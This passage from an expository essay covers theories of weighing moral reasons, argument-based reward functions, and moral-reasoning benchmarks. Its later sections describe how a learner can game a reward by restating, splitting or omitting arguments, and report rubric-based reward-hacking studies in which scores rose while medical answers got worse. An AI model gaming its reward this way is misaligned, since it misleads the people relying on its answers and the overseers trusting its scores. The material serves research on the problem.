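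Parity doesn't explain heroism, though. The rescue is better than staying outside, so the two aren't on a par, and the simple rule still makes the rescue a duty. Gert's two weights can explain why the rescue is optional, and his *Requiring and justifying* argues that they explain such choices better than incommensurability does. But the two ideas are compatible. Some choices may be optional because the reasons are on a par, and others because one side has a lot of justifying weight.

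### Could everything be comparable after all?

Dorr and colleagues argue that if two things can each be assessed for how good they are, then either one is better than the other or they are equally good. They think the same is true of other comparisons, including how much reason there is to do something.

Part of their evidence comes from ordinary reasoning. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. But if the papers could be on a par, Taylor's might not be as good as Kyle's even though Kyle's wasn't better.

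Their other main argument uses the principle that anything good is better than anything of the same sort that isn't good. Suppose a clarinettist's career is good if it pays $40,010 a year and not good if it pays $40,000. Any legal career that is good is then better than the $40,000 music career, and any legal career that isn't good is worse than the $40,010 one. So no legal career can be on a par with both.

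Defenders of parity could reply that this happens only at the boundary between good careers and the rest. But a similar argument applies at the boundaries between good and very good careers and between very good and extremely good ones. At each boundary, a difference of ten dollars would have to rule out parity, although the original test assumed that ten dollars was too little to matter. And nothing about a trade-off between music and money would make it easier to judge at these boundaries.

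*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) rejects the arguments based on this principle. Someone who finds parity obvious could also start from parity and conclude that a good career isn't always better than one that isn't good. But that would be a strange thing to say about careers, so the argument does give some reason to doubt parity.

Dorr and colleagues think vagueness explains why the test of small improvements seems so convincing even if everything is comparable. People say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't not bald either, meaning that he isn't *definitely* one or the other. In the same way, perhaps neither career is definitely better and the two aren't definitely equal, even though either one must be better or they must be equal.

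They add that the test would also rule out ordinary claims that two things are equal. If the head of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be silly to object that teaching one more class would have given one of them the better CV, because we often call things equal when we are ignoring small differences.

Dorr and colleagues conclude in a companion paper that their view implies there is almost always one thing you ought to do. But this doesn't make a score any easier to produce. If it is vague which of two careers is better, nobody has grounds to believe a total that puts one ahead by 0.001. And if what you ought to do is whatever is best, you may still not be required to do it.

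### Reasons to leave other reasons out

Joseph Raz thinks some reasons are about which other reasons you may act on. Suppose you promise your partner that when you decide how to spend your bonus, you will consider only what is best for your daughter. You then see an espresso machine you would enjoy. Your promise gives you what Raz calls an exclusionary reason not to act on that enjoyment, even though the enjoyment remains just as strong a reason to buy the machine.

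Suppose your enjoyment weighs 30, and your daughter is already so happy that spending the money on her would do only 5 units of good. The total then favours buying the machine by 25. Raz thinks you may still have to spend the money on her, so it can be wrong to follow the balance of reasons even when you have weighed them correctly.

The promise counts against buying the machine for your own enjoyment. Suppose your daughter loves hot chocolate, and a machine that froths milk is the best thing you could buy for her. The promise doesn't count against buying it for that reason, so we can't treat it as an ordinary reason against the purchase, with a weight of, say, 40. A score for the purchase can't represent this distinction, because the purchase is the same whichever reason you act on.

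On Raz's view, people should sometimes act against the balance of reasons. He regards this as a strength, but Chang, Cullity and several others regard it as a defect. They could say that breaking a promise to your partner matters a great deal, and that the balance favours the machine only because the tally left this out. In the hot chocolate case, we could add a reason against deciding selfishly instead of a reason against the machine. The scorer would then have to score ways of deciding as well as actions.

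Daniel Whiting doubts that exclusionary reasons are really reasons, because he thinks nobody can act on them. You can, for a reason, refrain from buying something, but he denies that you can, for a reason, refrain from *buying it for a particular reason*. Sophie Keeling (not the Keeling who criticised adding reasons) replies that we have as much control over the reasons we act on as we have over our beliefs, which people routinely call rational or irrational.

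A similar problem arises with evidence. Suppose you are flying a plane at high altitude and calculate that you have enough fuel. You then learn there is a 50% chance that you have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that causes mistakes in reasoning. If the calculation is correct, it still shows that you have enough fuel, but it would be reckless to rely on it. Some philosophers say that the news about hypoxia excludes the calculation from your reasoning without making it weaker evidence. The same could happen to a tally of reasons if the person who made it was drunk, biased or very tired.

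### Ranking actions without a single scale

These views differ in how much of a ranking they allow, and none of them needs to deny that reasons have weights.

| View | Can we rank actions from best to worst? | Does one fixed number per action settle what we may do? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, with everything comparable | yes | yes |
| Justifying and requiring weight | yes, by requiring weight or a third weight | no |
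| Weight depends on the alternative | only if the comparisons don't form a circle | no |
| Parity | only partly | no |
| Exclusionary reasons | yes, but the top action may be the wrong one | no |

If weights can change with the alternative, there could be more reason for A than for B, more for B than for C, and more for C than for A. Such a circle would be a serious problem, because no option would be best and the simple rule would forbid all three. Kamm's case doesn't have this structure, but the idea that weight depends on the alternative allows it. Dorr and colleagues, however, think that comparisons like "more reason" can't run in a circle.

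Parity rules out a single scale for a simpler reason. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so no pair of numbers can represent two things that are on a par. We can represent them with several scales at once. Suppose the music career scores 9 for satisfaction and 3 for pay, and the legal career scores 4 and 8. If a point of satisfaction is worth w points of pay, and any value of w from 0.8 to 1.25 is reasonable, the totals are:

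| | w = 0.8 | w = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 10.2 | 14.25 |
| Music with slightly better pay (3.1) | 10.3 | 14.35 |
| Law | 11.2 | 13 |

The better-paid music career beats the original one on every reasonable scale. But neither music career beats law on every scale or loses to it on every scale. The test of small improvements is meant to detect this pattern. Someone who believes in parity can take the range of scales to show that neither law nor music is better. Dorr and colleagues could accept the same table and say that it is vague which scale is the right one.

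## How do existing systems accept and score moral arguments?

A program that scores actions needs one rule for deciding which arguments to accept and another for turning the accepted ones into a number. The best-known acceptance rules come from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who in 1995 proposed a method that uses only the pattern of attacks between arguments, not their content.

Each argument is a point, and each attack is an arrow from one point to another. Here is a version of Ana's case with four arguments:

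| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| **Lift:** Ana should drive the stranger to hospital, because his wrist is broken | Promise |
| **Promise:** Ana should go to Ben's, because she promised | Lift |
| **Threat:** the promise doesn't bind her, because Ben threatened to publish her diary | Promise |
| **Joke:** the threat doesn't matter, because Ben was joking and Ana knew it | Threat |

Lift and Promise attack each other because Ana can't do both. Chaput, in *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a thesis chapter, paraphrases Dung's definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if its members attack everything that attacks that argument. The "grounded extension" is the smallest conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. We can find it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks:

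1. Nothing attacks Joke, so we accept it.
2. Joke attacks Threat, so we reject Threat.
3. Lift and Promise now have only each other as attackers. No accepted argument defends either one, so both stay undecided.

The grounded extension therefore contains only Joke, which doesn't determine what Ana should do. If we delete Joke, nothing attacks Threat, so we accept Threat, reject Promise and accept Lift.

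Dung also defined more permissive rules. With all four arguments, {Joke, Lift} and {Joke, Promise} are both conflict-free and defend all their members, much as Horty's logic can have two stable sets. Chaput prefers the grounded extension because there is always exactly one and a computer can find it quickly.

An argument is accepted in this sense if accepted arguments answer every attack on it, but it may still be unsound. Acceptance also doesn't depend on how much each reason weighs, since the graph doesn't include Ana's weights of 60 and 20. Suppose a bystander argues that the trip would use fuel and draws an arrow from this argument to Lift. If nothing attacks the new argument, the method rejects Lift, although the fuel weighs 5 and the treatment weighs 60.

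Designers can choose which arrows to draw by comparing the weights of the reasons. If the treatment outweighs the promise, they can erase the arrow from Promise to Lift, and the grounded extension becomes {Joke, Lift}. But this requires someone to weigh the two reasons before the program runs.

### What happens when someone repeats an argument?

Suppose we delete Joke again, and another bystander adds a copy of Lift, "drive him, because he has fractured his wrist", with the same arrows. The grounded extension grows from {Threat, Lift} to {Threat, Lift, the copy}. The original arguments keep their status, but two accepted arguments now support the lift. Under Dung's method, this repetition therefore matters only if someone counts the accepted arguments.

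A copy can distort the result more if an arrow is missing. Suppose someone rewords Promise as "she gave Ben her word", but nobody draws an arrow from Threat to the new version. The new version and Lift then attack each other, so Lift becomes undecided.

Henry Prakken proposed three principles in 2005 for combining several arguments for the same conclusion:

- The combination may be weaker than its parts, as with heat and rain.
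- Once arguments combine, their parts no longer count separately.
- A flawed argument can't join the combination.

These principles allow three wordings of Ana's promise to have a combined weight of 20, because adding an argument needn't make the combination stronger. They also rule out counting both the combined case and its parts. But they don't determine how strong the combination is, so somebody still has to notice that the three wordings express the same reason.

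Other methods give each argument a degree of strength instead of accepting or rejecting it. One of the simplest is the h-categoriser, which Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter introduced in 2001:

strength of an argument = 1 ÷ (1 + total strength of its attackers)

Joke has no attackers, so its strength is 1. Threat has a strength of 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. Lift and Promise depend on each other, so we have to solve two equations together:

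L = 1 ÷ (1 + P)

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + L)

The solution is L ≈ 0.69 and P ≈ 0.46. Lift scores higher because Threat keeps half its strength even though Joke rebuts it, not because a broken wrist matters more than a promise. Without Threat and Joke, Lift and Promise would both have a strength of about 0.62.

Repeating an argument changes these numbers directly. If every version of Lift has the same arrows, the results are:

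| Versions of Lift | Strength of each version | Strength of Promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The copies don't support one another, but each one weakens Promise, and a weaker Promise does less damage to all of them.

### Turning accepted arguments into a reward

Chaput uses the grounded extension to train learners in a simulated energy network by reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and gradually favors those that earn higher rewards. In the small version, 20 households, 5 offices and a school repeatedly decide how much energy to use, store, buy or give away. Four "judges" reward them, each for a different moral value: secure supply, affordability, equal comfort for everyone, and little trade with the national grid. Benoît Alcaraz worked on the argument-based judges, and *AJAR* (2023) presents this approach as a general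 framework.

Designers write a graph of arguments for each judge. Some arguments count for an action, some count against it, and others are neutral but can attack the rest. Each argument has a test for whether it currently applies. After a learner acts, the judge removes the arguments that don't apply, computes the grounded extension to determine which of the rest are accepted, and compares the accepted pros with the accepted cons. For example, "the learner gave energy away" might be a pro. If learners start hoarding energy to give away later, designers can add the argument "the learner hoarded energy at the previous step" and let it attack that pro.

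Chaput tries five functions for turning the accepted arguments into a number. In the table, p and c are the numbers of accepted pros and cons, P and C are the total numbers of pros and cons in the graph, and m is the largest p + c so far. The last three columns assume that P, C and m are all 4.

| Function | Formula | 3 pros, 0 cons | 4 pros, 0 cons | 1 pro, 3 cons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | p ÷ (p + c), or 0.5 if both are 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
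| diff | p/P − c/C | 0.75 | 1 | −0.5 |
| ratio | (p² − c²) ÷ m | 2.25 | 4 | −2 |
| grad | 0.5 + 0.5p/P − 0.5c/C | 0.88 | 1 | 0.25 |
| offset | (1 + p) ÷ (1 + c), but at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Chaput describes problems with most of these functions. "Simple" gives the same reward for three pros as for four when there are no cons. "Diff" can make a perfect reward impossible, because some arguments may never apply together. The meaning of a "ratio" reward changes whenever m rises during training. "Offset" doesn't increase with extra pros once it reaches 1. "Grad" resembles "diff" but stays between 0 and 1. Chaput concludes that choosing a function is not trivial, and suggests borrowing from theories of how to combine conflicting judgements or weighting the arguments.

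*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) proposes that, when values are combined, adding a morally positive value should always raise the total. "Simple" and "offset" sometimes break this rule, as the first of these problems shows. But a function that obeys it will also give a higher total when someone lists the same positive value twice, unless the repetition is removed first.

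None of the five functions uses explicit weights, but the number of arguments designers write has a similar effect. Under "grad", each accepted pro adds 0.5/P and each accepted con subtracts 0.5/C, where P and C are the numbers of possible pros and cons in the graph. If a graph has 2 possible pros and 10 possible cons, each accepted pro adds 0.25 and each accepted con subtracts 0.05. Splitting a pro into two would reduce the effect of every other pro.

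Designers can also use this effect deliberately. One of Chaput's examples has separate arguments that apply when a learner uses 10%, 20% or 30% more energy than average. If all three count against an action, a learner that uses 27% more triggers the first two. These arguments overlap, since using 20% more also means using 10% more, but the overlap is useful because the number of cons roughly indicates the size of the excess. With only the 10% argument, a learner that cut its excess from 20% to 12% would get no reward for the improvement.

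### Combining the judges

Each learner needs a single reward, so Chaput also has to combine the four judges' numbers. The reward can be their average or the lowest of them. Using the lowest means a learner can't neglect one moral value and make up for it elsewhere. If the lowest number is 0.2, the reward is 0.2 even if another judge gives 1. But if a badly designed graph never gives more than 0.2, the learner may get no credit for improving on anything else.

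The third option picks one judge's reward at random, with lower rewards more likely to be picked. The chance of picking a reward f is proportional to 1 − f, so rewards of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 have chances of 75%, 17% and 8%.

The learners' average reward at the end of training was above 0.9 for every combination of functions. "Offset", "grad" and "simple" did slightly better than the others. But Chaput measured success by the same rewards that trained the learners, and some functions give high rewards more easily. "Offset", for example, gives 1 whenever there are at least as many accepted pros as cons. So the results show that learners can be trained to earn these rewards, but not which function leads to the best behaviour.

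An earlier version used logical rules instead of arguments. Each judge labeled each part of an action, such as the amount of energy bought, "moral", "immoral" or "neutral". The judge's score was the share of "moral" labels among its non-neutral ones, and the reward was the average of the judges' scores. For example, if one judge labeled one part moral and the rest neutral, it scored 1. If another labeled one part moral and two immoral, it scored 1/3, making the reward 2/3. With only one judge active, learners scored nearly 1 for affordability or secure supply, but about 0.5 for equal comfort.

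### Seven rules for Ana's four reasons

Giving arguments weights, as Chaput suggests, still leaves the question of how to combine them. Knoks, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing*, compare six rules. They treat simple counting as addition with equal weights. Applied to Ana's lift, with 60 for it and 20, 10 and 5 against, the rules give these verdicts:

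| The lift is required if | Verdict | Verdict if the promise appears three times |
|---|---|---|
| there are more reasons for it (simple counting) | forbidden | forbidden |
| the sum of the weights for it is greater | required | forbidden |
| the product of the weights for it is greater | forbidden | forbidden |
| the heaviest reason is for it | required | required |
| the sum for it is greater, ignoring weights of 5 or less | required | forbidden |
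| the sum for it is more than twice the sum against | optional | optional |
| the sum for it is more than 100 | forbidden | forbidden |

The product rule forbids the lift because 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000, which is more than 60. But if we measure every weight in units ten times as large, we compare 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 with 6, and the rule requires the lift. The rule isn't much use for weighing reasons because its verdict depends on the choice of unit.

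Knoks and colleagues then test the six rules against general principles, assuming that each reason's weight is the same in every situation. One principle, based on Franklin's method of striking out, is that removing a pro and a con of equal weight shouldn't change the verdict. Addition passes this test, but the heaviest-reason rule fails it. Suppose an action has one reason for it, weighing 60, and two against it, weighing 60 and 20. The heaviest reasons tie, so the action is optional. If we strike out the two 60s, only the 20 against remains, and the action becomes forbidden.

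Another principle requires that if two lists of reasons support the same verdict, the combined list support it too. Of the six rules, only the heaviest-reason rule satisfies this. Suppose two members of a committee both list the same reason for a plan, with a weight of 10, and each lists a reason against it that the other does not, with a weight of 6. Under addition, each list favours the plan by 10 − 6 = 4, but the combined list opposes it, with a total of 10 − 12 = −2. This seems to be a point in favour of addition, because the two members relied on the same reason and it should count only once.

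Addition also lets any new reason, however small, break a tie. But if weights can change freely between situations, addition satisfies none of these principles. Knoks and colleagues' framework allows such changes, so its guarantees hold only if those changes are limited in some way.

### Learning weights from solved cases

None of these rules specifies where the weights come from. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit try to learn them from cases whose correct verdicts are already known (*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, 2024). This automates Tucker's suggestion that we infer weights from verdicts. Their model also includes amplifiers, attenuators and disablers (which they call "undercutters").

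Their example is a choice between eating a piece of cake, as you promised your mother you would, and giving it to your hungry niece, who stole a toy earlier. The weights come from the paper:

| | Eat the cake | Give it to your niece |
|---|---|---|
| At first | promise 2 + your pleasure 2 = 4 | hunger 3 + her pleasure 2 − theft 3 = 2 |
| Later | promise 0 + your pleasure 2 = 2 | hunger 3 + her pleasure 2 − theft 1 = 4 |

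The verdict changes because your mother releases you from the promise, which disables it as a reason, and your niece regrets the theft, which reduces the theft's weight by 2.

Alcaraz and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to learn the weights. It starts with ten sets of weights and scores each set by how many training cases it gets right. It keeps the better sets, mixes some of them together, makes small random changes, and repeats this up to 100 times. The researchers trained it on 200 cases with five options each and tested it on 300 others.

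With 50 considerations, the learned weights gave the right verdict in about 90% of new cases when modifiers added to or subtracted from a reason's weight, and in 92% to 95% with three other formulas for the modifiers. When the researchers gave every consideration the same weight, accuracy was between 62% and 73%. So most of the accuracy came from knowing which considerations were relevant to which options, and learning the weights added 22 to 28 percentage points. Accuracy stayed at 90% or more even when each training verdict had a 40% chance of being replaced at random.

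All these cases were artificial, though. The researchers produced the correct verdicts by choosing hidden weights and adding up the reasons. The experiment therefore shows that a program can recover the weights if moral reasons add up, but not that they do. Somebody also has to list the considerations and work out how they affect one another. The researchers suggest professional ethicists might do this, and say the method isn't ready for real decisions.

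### One reward or several?

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask whether a reward in reinforcement learning can represent moral reasons. Suppose a learner gets a reward of −5 for an action. We could call the −5 a reason against the action, but an action usually has several reasons for and against it, and the learner gets only one number. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that they are just numbers that we can always add.

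If we instead treat a reward as a measure of how good an action is in some respect, a single reward can cover only one respect. Smoking a cigarette is pleasant and unhealthy, and a single reward can't represent both facts. Chaput similarly argues that combining the judges' rewards settles moral dilemmas in advance, so the learner can't recognise them. In later work, Chaput therefore sends each judge's reward to the learner separately.

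Knoks and Slavkovik apply their argument to two existing systems. Noothigattu and colleagues trained a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, even though the game awards 200 points for eating one. They learned a second set of rewards from examples of good play and had another algorithm choose between pursuing those rewards and pursuing game points. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the second set mixes game points with moral penalties, so no part of the system represents morality alone.

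They prefer the work of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward and ranks the values. The learner first does as well as it can on the highest-ranked value, then on the next, and so on. Separate rewards would help a learner distinguish kinds of reasons, but the ranking is the same in every situation, and the learner still needs to know how much each kind matters in the situation at hand.

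### MoReBench

Developers of language models have scored the reasoning instead of the action. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for judging answers to them. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. The researchers asked them to cover every important consideration, limit each criterion to a single idea, and avoid overlap.

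Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful), with no zero. An answer scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse. One way to calculate this is

score = 100 × (weight of criteria satisfied) ÷ (total weight, ignoring signs)

where satisfying a negative criterion means avoiding the fault it describes. Suppose a rubric for Ana's case gives +3 for recognising the stranger's injury, +2 for considering the promise, +1 for suggesting that she phone Ben, and −3 for recommending something dangerous. An answer that forgets the promise but does everything else right scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 3) ÷ 9 ≈ 78. On this calculation, a blank answer also earns 33 for avoiding dangerous advice. In *MoReBench* as a whole, negative criteria carry only about a tenth of the total weight, so the effect would be much smaller.

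These weights measure how much each feature contributes to a good answer, whichever action the answer recommends, rather than how strongly a reason supports an action. The researchers tested this by asking experts to write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two groups had nearly the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, so a high score doesn't show that the recommended action is right.

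A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The researchers chose an inexpensive one, GPT-oss-120b, after comparing its decisions with those of human experts. Its lowest F1 score across several categories was 76 out of 100 (F1 measures agreement and penalizes both missed criteria and wrongly credited ones). The best judge they tried scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much.

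The researchers applied the rubrics mainly to the reasoning that models produce before they answer, or to summaries of it. The 14 models met, on average, 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other logically. They met between 50% and 54% of the criteria for identifying considerations, reasoning clearly and giving helpful guidance. Scores barely correlated with performance in mathematics, coding or general reasoning, and the largest model in a family never scored highest. The researchers suspect that smaller models write out more of their steps and so meet more criteria. They therefore also report a score per 1,000 characters, on which the largest model usually came first in its family.

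### How much do the criteria's words matter?

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) report newer scores and argue that the original rubrics make models look worse than they are. They scored 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 500 public dilemmas. The average was 70.9. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 69.7, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 70.2.

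They also asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, rubrics by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the human rubrics' content, by weight. The same models' ordinary answers had scored between 68 and 72, so models often leave out considerations that they can list when asked. But rubrics by a model with only three billion parameters covered 81%, which suggests that either most of the considerations are easy to think of or the judge scores too leniently.

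The wording of a criterion also affects how often answers meet it. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which a human criterion and a model-written one made the same point or a closely related one, and applied both to the same answer. Answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%. Even in the pairs with the most similar content, they met the human version less often, at 89.1% compared with 93.1%. The human versions often had extra conditions, such as requiring a solution to be both "suitable and humane".

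Chiu and colleagues told the philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite criteria that broke this rule, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. The two models changed 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria, or 44%. When the researchers rescored the same answers against the revised criteria, the average rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. Some of the original criteria were probably too narrow. But removing conditions from a criterion makes it easier to meet, so a higher average doesn't show that the new rubrics are more accurate. The new rubrics also separate the models less well, since the gap between the best and worst fell from 11.7 points to 7.6.

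## How can a learner exploit the number and wording of arguments?

Zhu and Lazar raised every model's score by rewriting the criteria, without changing any answers. Wording matters even more when the score is also a training reward, because training then changes the answers to raise the score. Developers score many of the learner's answers, and an algorithm then adjusts the learner to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

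Suppose the reward is the weighted sum of accepted arguments, and a learner restates one argument n times. If each restatement has a weight of w and the judge accepts it with probability p, it adds pw to the score on average, so

expected score = score without the restatements + npw

Restating an argument doesn't make the action any better, but each restatement raises the expected score as long as p and w are above zero. This is true even if the judge tends to accept or reject all the restatements together, because expected values add whether or not the judgments are independent. Under a raw count, restating a trivial point raises the expected score as much as restating an important one.

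A judge can limit the gain from restating an argument by becoming less likely to accept each new version. Suppose the first restatement has probability p of being accepted, and each later one is r times as likely to be accepted as the one before, with r below 1. If the argument has weight w, the restatements add no more than pw ÷ (1 − r) on average, however many there are. For Ana's promise, with a weight of 20 and a p of 0.5, the limit is 20 when r is 0.5 and 100 when r is 0.9.

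### Four ways to raise a score

A learner has at least four ways to raise its score without finding a better action. It can restate an argument, split one consideration into several, choose an action that is easy to argue for, or leave out arguments against the action it chooses.

Suppose a language model advises Ana, and its reward is the score of the action it recommends. If every reason counts once, the lift scores +25 and going to Ben's scores −25. If the judge accepts half of all restatements, each restatement of the promise adds 10 on average, so six of them raise the score for going to Ben's to −25 + 60 = +35, above the lift's original score. But each restatement of the stranger's need adds 30, so six of those raise the lift to 25 + 180 = +205. A model that can restate anything will therefore still recommend the lift. That advice is right, but the score of 205 doesn't measure how strong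 Ana's reasons are. Under a raw count, the advice would also be wrong, because going to Ben's starts at +2 and the lift at −2, and each restatement adds 0.5 to either, so restating both equally never closes the gap.

Splitting is harder to detect because the parts differ. A learner could split the promise into "I would break my word", "Ben would trust me less" and "friends should be able to rely on each other". A raw count would then include three arguments instead of one. A weighted sum would rise if the judge weighed each part separately and, as people tend to do, gave them more total weight than the promise deserves.

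A model can also go wrong while giving just one argument for each action. Suppose the judge accepts the argument from the promise 80% of the time, because anyone can check what Ana said, but accepts the argument from the broken wrist only 20% of the time, because nobody has examined it. Leaving aside the boxes and the fuel, the expected scores are:

- giving the lift: 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 20 = −4
- going to Ben's: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = +4

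Training would push the model towards recommending Ben's, although the stranger's need matters three times as much as the promise. The reward depends on p × w, so a weighty reason that is hard to establish can count for less than a light one that is easy to establish.

Leaving out arguments can reverse a ranking too. An action with 100 units for it and 90 against scores +10, and one with 60 for it and 10 against scores +50. If the model outputs only the arguments in favour, the actions score 100 and 60, so the worse action scores higher.

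A learner can restate arguments, split them or leave things out only if it writes its own arguments, or at least influences which ones reach the judge. It doesn't need either ability to choose actions that are easy to argue for. Suppose the designers of an energy network write four arguments for sharing energy with neighbours and one for keeping a reserve for the school. Under a raw count, a learner earns 4 for sharing and 1 for keeping the reserve, however much the reserve matters. The learner benefits from the designers' repetitions. It can also benefit from their omissions by choosing actions whose drawbacks nobody listed, as in Chaput's example of a learner that hoards energy in order to give it away later.

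Mistakes in a list also lead a learner to choose wrongly more often when it has more actions to choose from. Suppose the best action deserves a score of 10, every other action deserves 0, and mistakes in the list are equally likely to raise or lower each score by 20. With one alternative, the learner picks the wrong action 25% of the time, when the best action scores −10 and the other scores +20. With ten alternatives, at least one almost always scores +20, so the learner picks a wrong action nearly every time the best action scores −10, which is about 50% of the time overall.

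### What changes with a rubric

The best evidence on these incentives comes from language models that learn from rubrics. A rubric fixes its criteria in advance, and each criterion pays only once. If a model makes the same point n times, and each attempt has an independent chance p of satisfying the judge, the expected credit is

w × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

If a criterion has a weight of 3 and each attempt has a probability p = 0.5 of meeting it, the expected score is 1.5 after one attempt, 2.25 after two and about 2.6 after three, and it never exceeds 3. Restating an argument therefore raises the score much less under a rubric than in an open-ended list of arguments. But a model can still gain points by meeting the easiest criteria, and it loses no points for faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

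Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the intended task better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions, each with its own rubric. An answer's reward was the share of the rubric's total weight it earned by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones, much as in *MoReBench*.

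Each training run used one language model as the judge. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also evaluated the answers, but did not affect the training. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92% of both.

With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. In medicine, the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training, and in science from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same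 growth as the small one when trained on medical questions with the weaker judge.

The two judges made similar mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the cases, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer at most implied, and in 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the right one. Each mistake makes a point more likely to be accepted than it should be, and training then makes such points more common.

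A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. For the medical model that had trained with the stronger judge, the panel compared answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. On 432 questions, a majority of the panel chose a winner both times. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 373 of these questions. Without it, they preferred the *original* model's answer on 355. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

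| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the content of the rubrics explains the decline. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what each one rewards. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as false or invented claims, had 8.6%. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the avoidance criteria to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

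The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As answers to the same question met more of the criteria for including content, they got longer and contained more false claims. But the proportion of false claims hardly changed, so the model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

These are correlations, and each setting had only one training run. The panel was made up of language models, though they agreed with human experts about as often as experts agree with one another in similar work. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02, so the size of the drop depends on the questions.

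### Is adding up the criteria to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives better evidence about causes, because the researchers changed one thing at a time. Before any training, they took a model's answers to 300 medical cases, edited them, and recorded how the reward changed:

| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer but keep its meaning | about +1 |
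| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Rewording alone made little difference to the score, as expected when each criterion counts only once. Mentioning something new raised it far more. If these effects add up, an answer that drops its most important advice but mentions one new item without discussing it would score more than six points higher than the original.

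The researchers explain this by comparing how much credit each criterion gives with how hard it is to meet. Recognising how urgent a case is can earn the same credit as reminding the patient to stay hydrated, but the reminder is much easier to produce. In a weighted sum, enough easy points make up for missing an important one. A learner can exploit a tally of moral reasons in the same way, by choosing whatever is easy to argue for.

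Training had the effect the edits suggested. A model with four billion parameters improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria written for each question, but its score on criteria that physicians had written and the training hadn't used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

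Length was more a symptom than a cause. Making the answers 42% shorter raised the score on the physicians' criteria only to 27.1. Changing how the criteria were combined, while keeping the wording of each one, recovered about a third of what the model had lost. So the damage depends at least partly on adding the criteria up separately.

The same kind of training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that models trained to write may work extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

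### Credit for nothing

Judges also give credit for points that an answer never makes. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after an operation and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

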